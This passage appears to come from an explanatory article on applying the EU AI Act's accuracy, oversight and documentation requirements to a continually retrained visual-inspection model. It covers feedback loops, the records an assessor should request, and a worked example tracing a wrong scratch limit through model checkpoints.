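According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must remove or minimize the risk that biased answers shape the data those systems later receive, and must deal with any feedback loops that remain. The inspection line has this kind of loop, because the model's flags determine which parts get a mark and so what the next checkpoint learns. Random audits and judging parts before seeing the model's answer both weaken the loop. The article also requires, where appropriate, protection against tampering with training data. The instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy, so the provider should check after each update that the declared figures still hold.

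According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page on human oversight, which shows the law as of July 27, 2026, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its answers and stop it safely. Each update can change the system's limits. An inspector who has learned that the model often mistakes reflections for scratches needs to know when that is no longer true and what errors the new checkpoint makes instead.

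### Records an assessor should ask for

The Act's technical documentation has to identify the system's version and its relation to earlier ones, according to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces further items from the same annex, including where the training data came from, how the provider selected and labeled it, and which changes it planned in advance. For a model trained on operators' marks, an assessor should ask for more detail:

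| Record | What it lets the assessor check |
|---|---|
| Every answer, with its photograph, checkpoint, settings and logged probability | What the model did, and whether training corrected for older answers |
| Every mark, with the inspector's code, the time, and whether the model's answer was visible | Who judged what, and whether fatigue or the model influenced them |
| Why each part was chosen for judgement, and with what probability | Whether the audit estimates are valid |
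| Deleted marks, second opinions and inspectors' error rates | How reliable the marks are |
| The reward program's version and each reward it produced | Whether the rewards can be recomputed |
| Each checkpoint's parent, and the marks used to train it, with their weights | Which judgements shaped which checkpoint |
| Test results, the limits set beforehand, who approved the release, and any rollbacks | Whether the plant followed its own procedure |

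The assessor can test these records by following one mistake through them. Suppose an inspector kept using an old 3 mm scratch limit for two weeks after the customer had changed it to 2 mm. The records show that checkpoint 14 was trained on the inspector's marks from those two weeks. Checkpoints 15 and 16 started from checkpoint 14, so they may have inherited the error even if they didn't use the marks. The engineers can correct the marks and retrain from checkpoint 13. The records can't show how much the wrong marks changed the model's behavior, so the engineers would have to measure that by comparing the retrained model with checkpoint 16 on scratches between 2 and 3 mm long.
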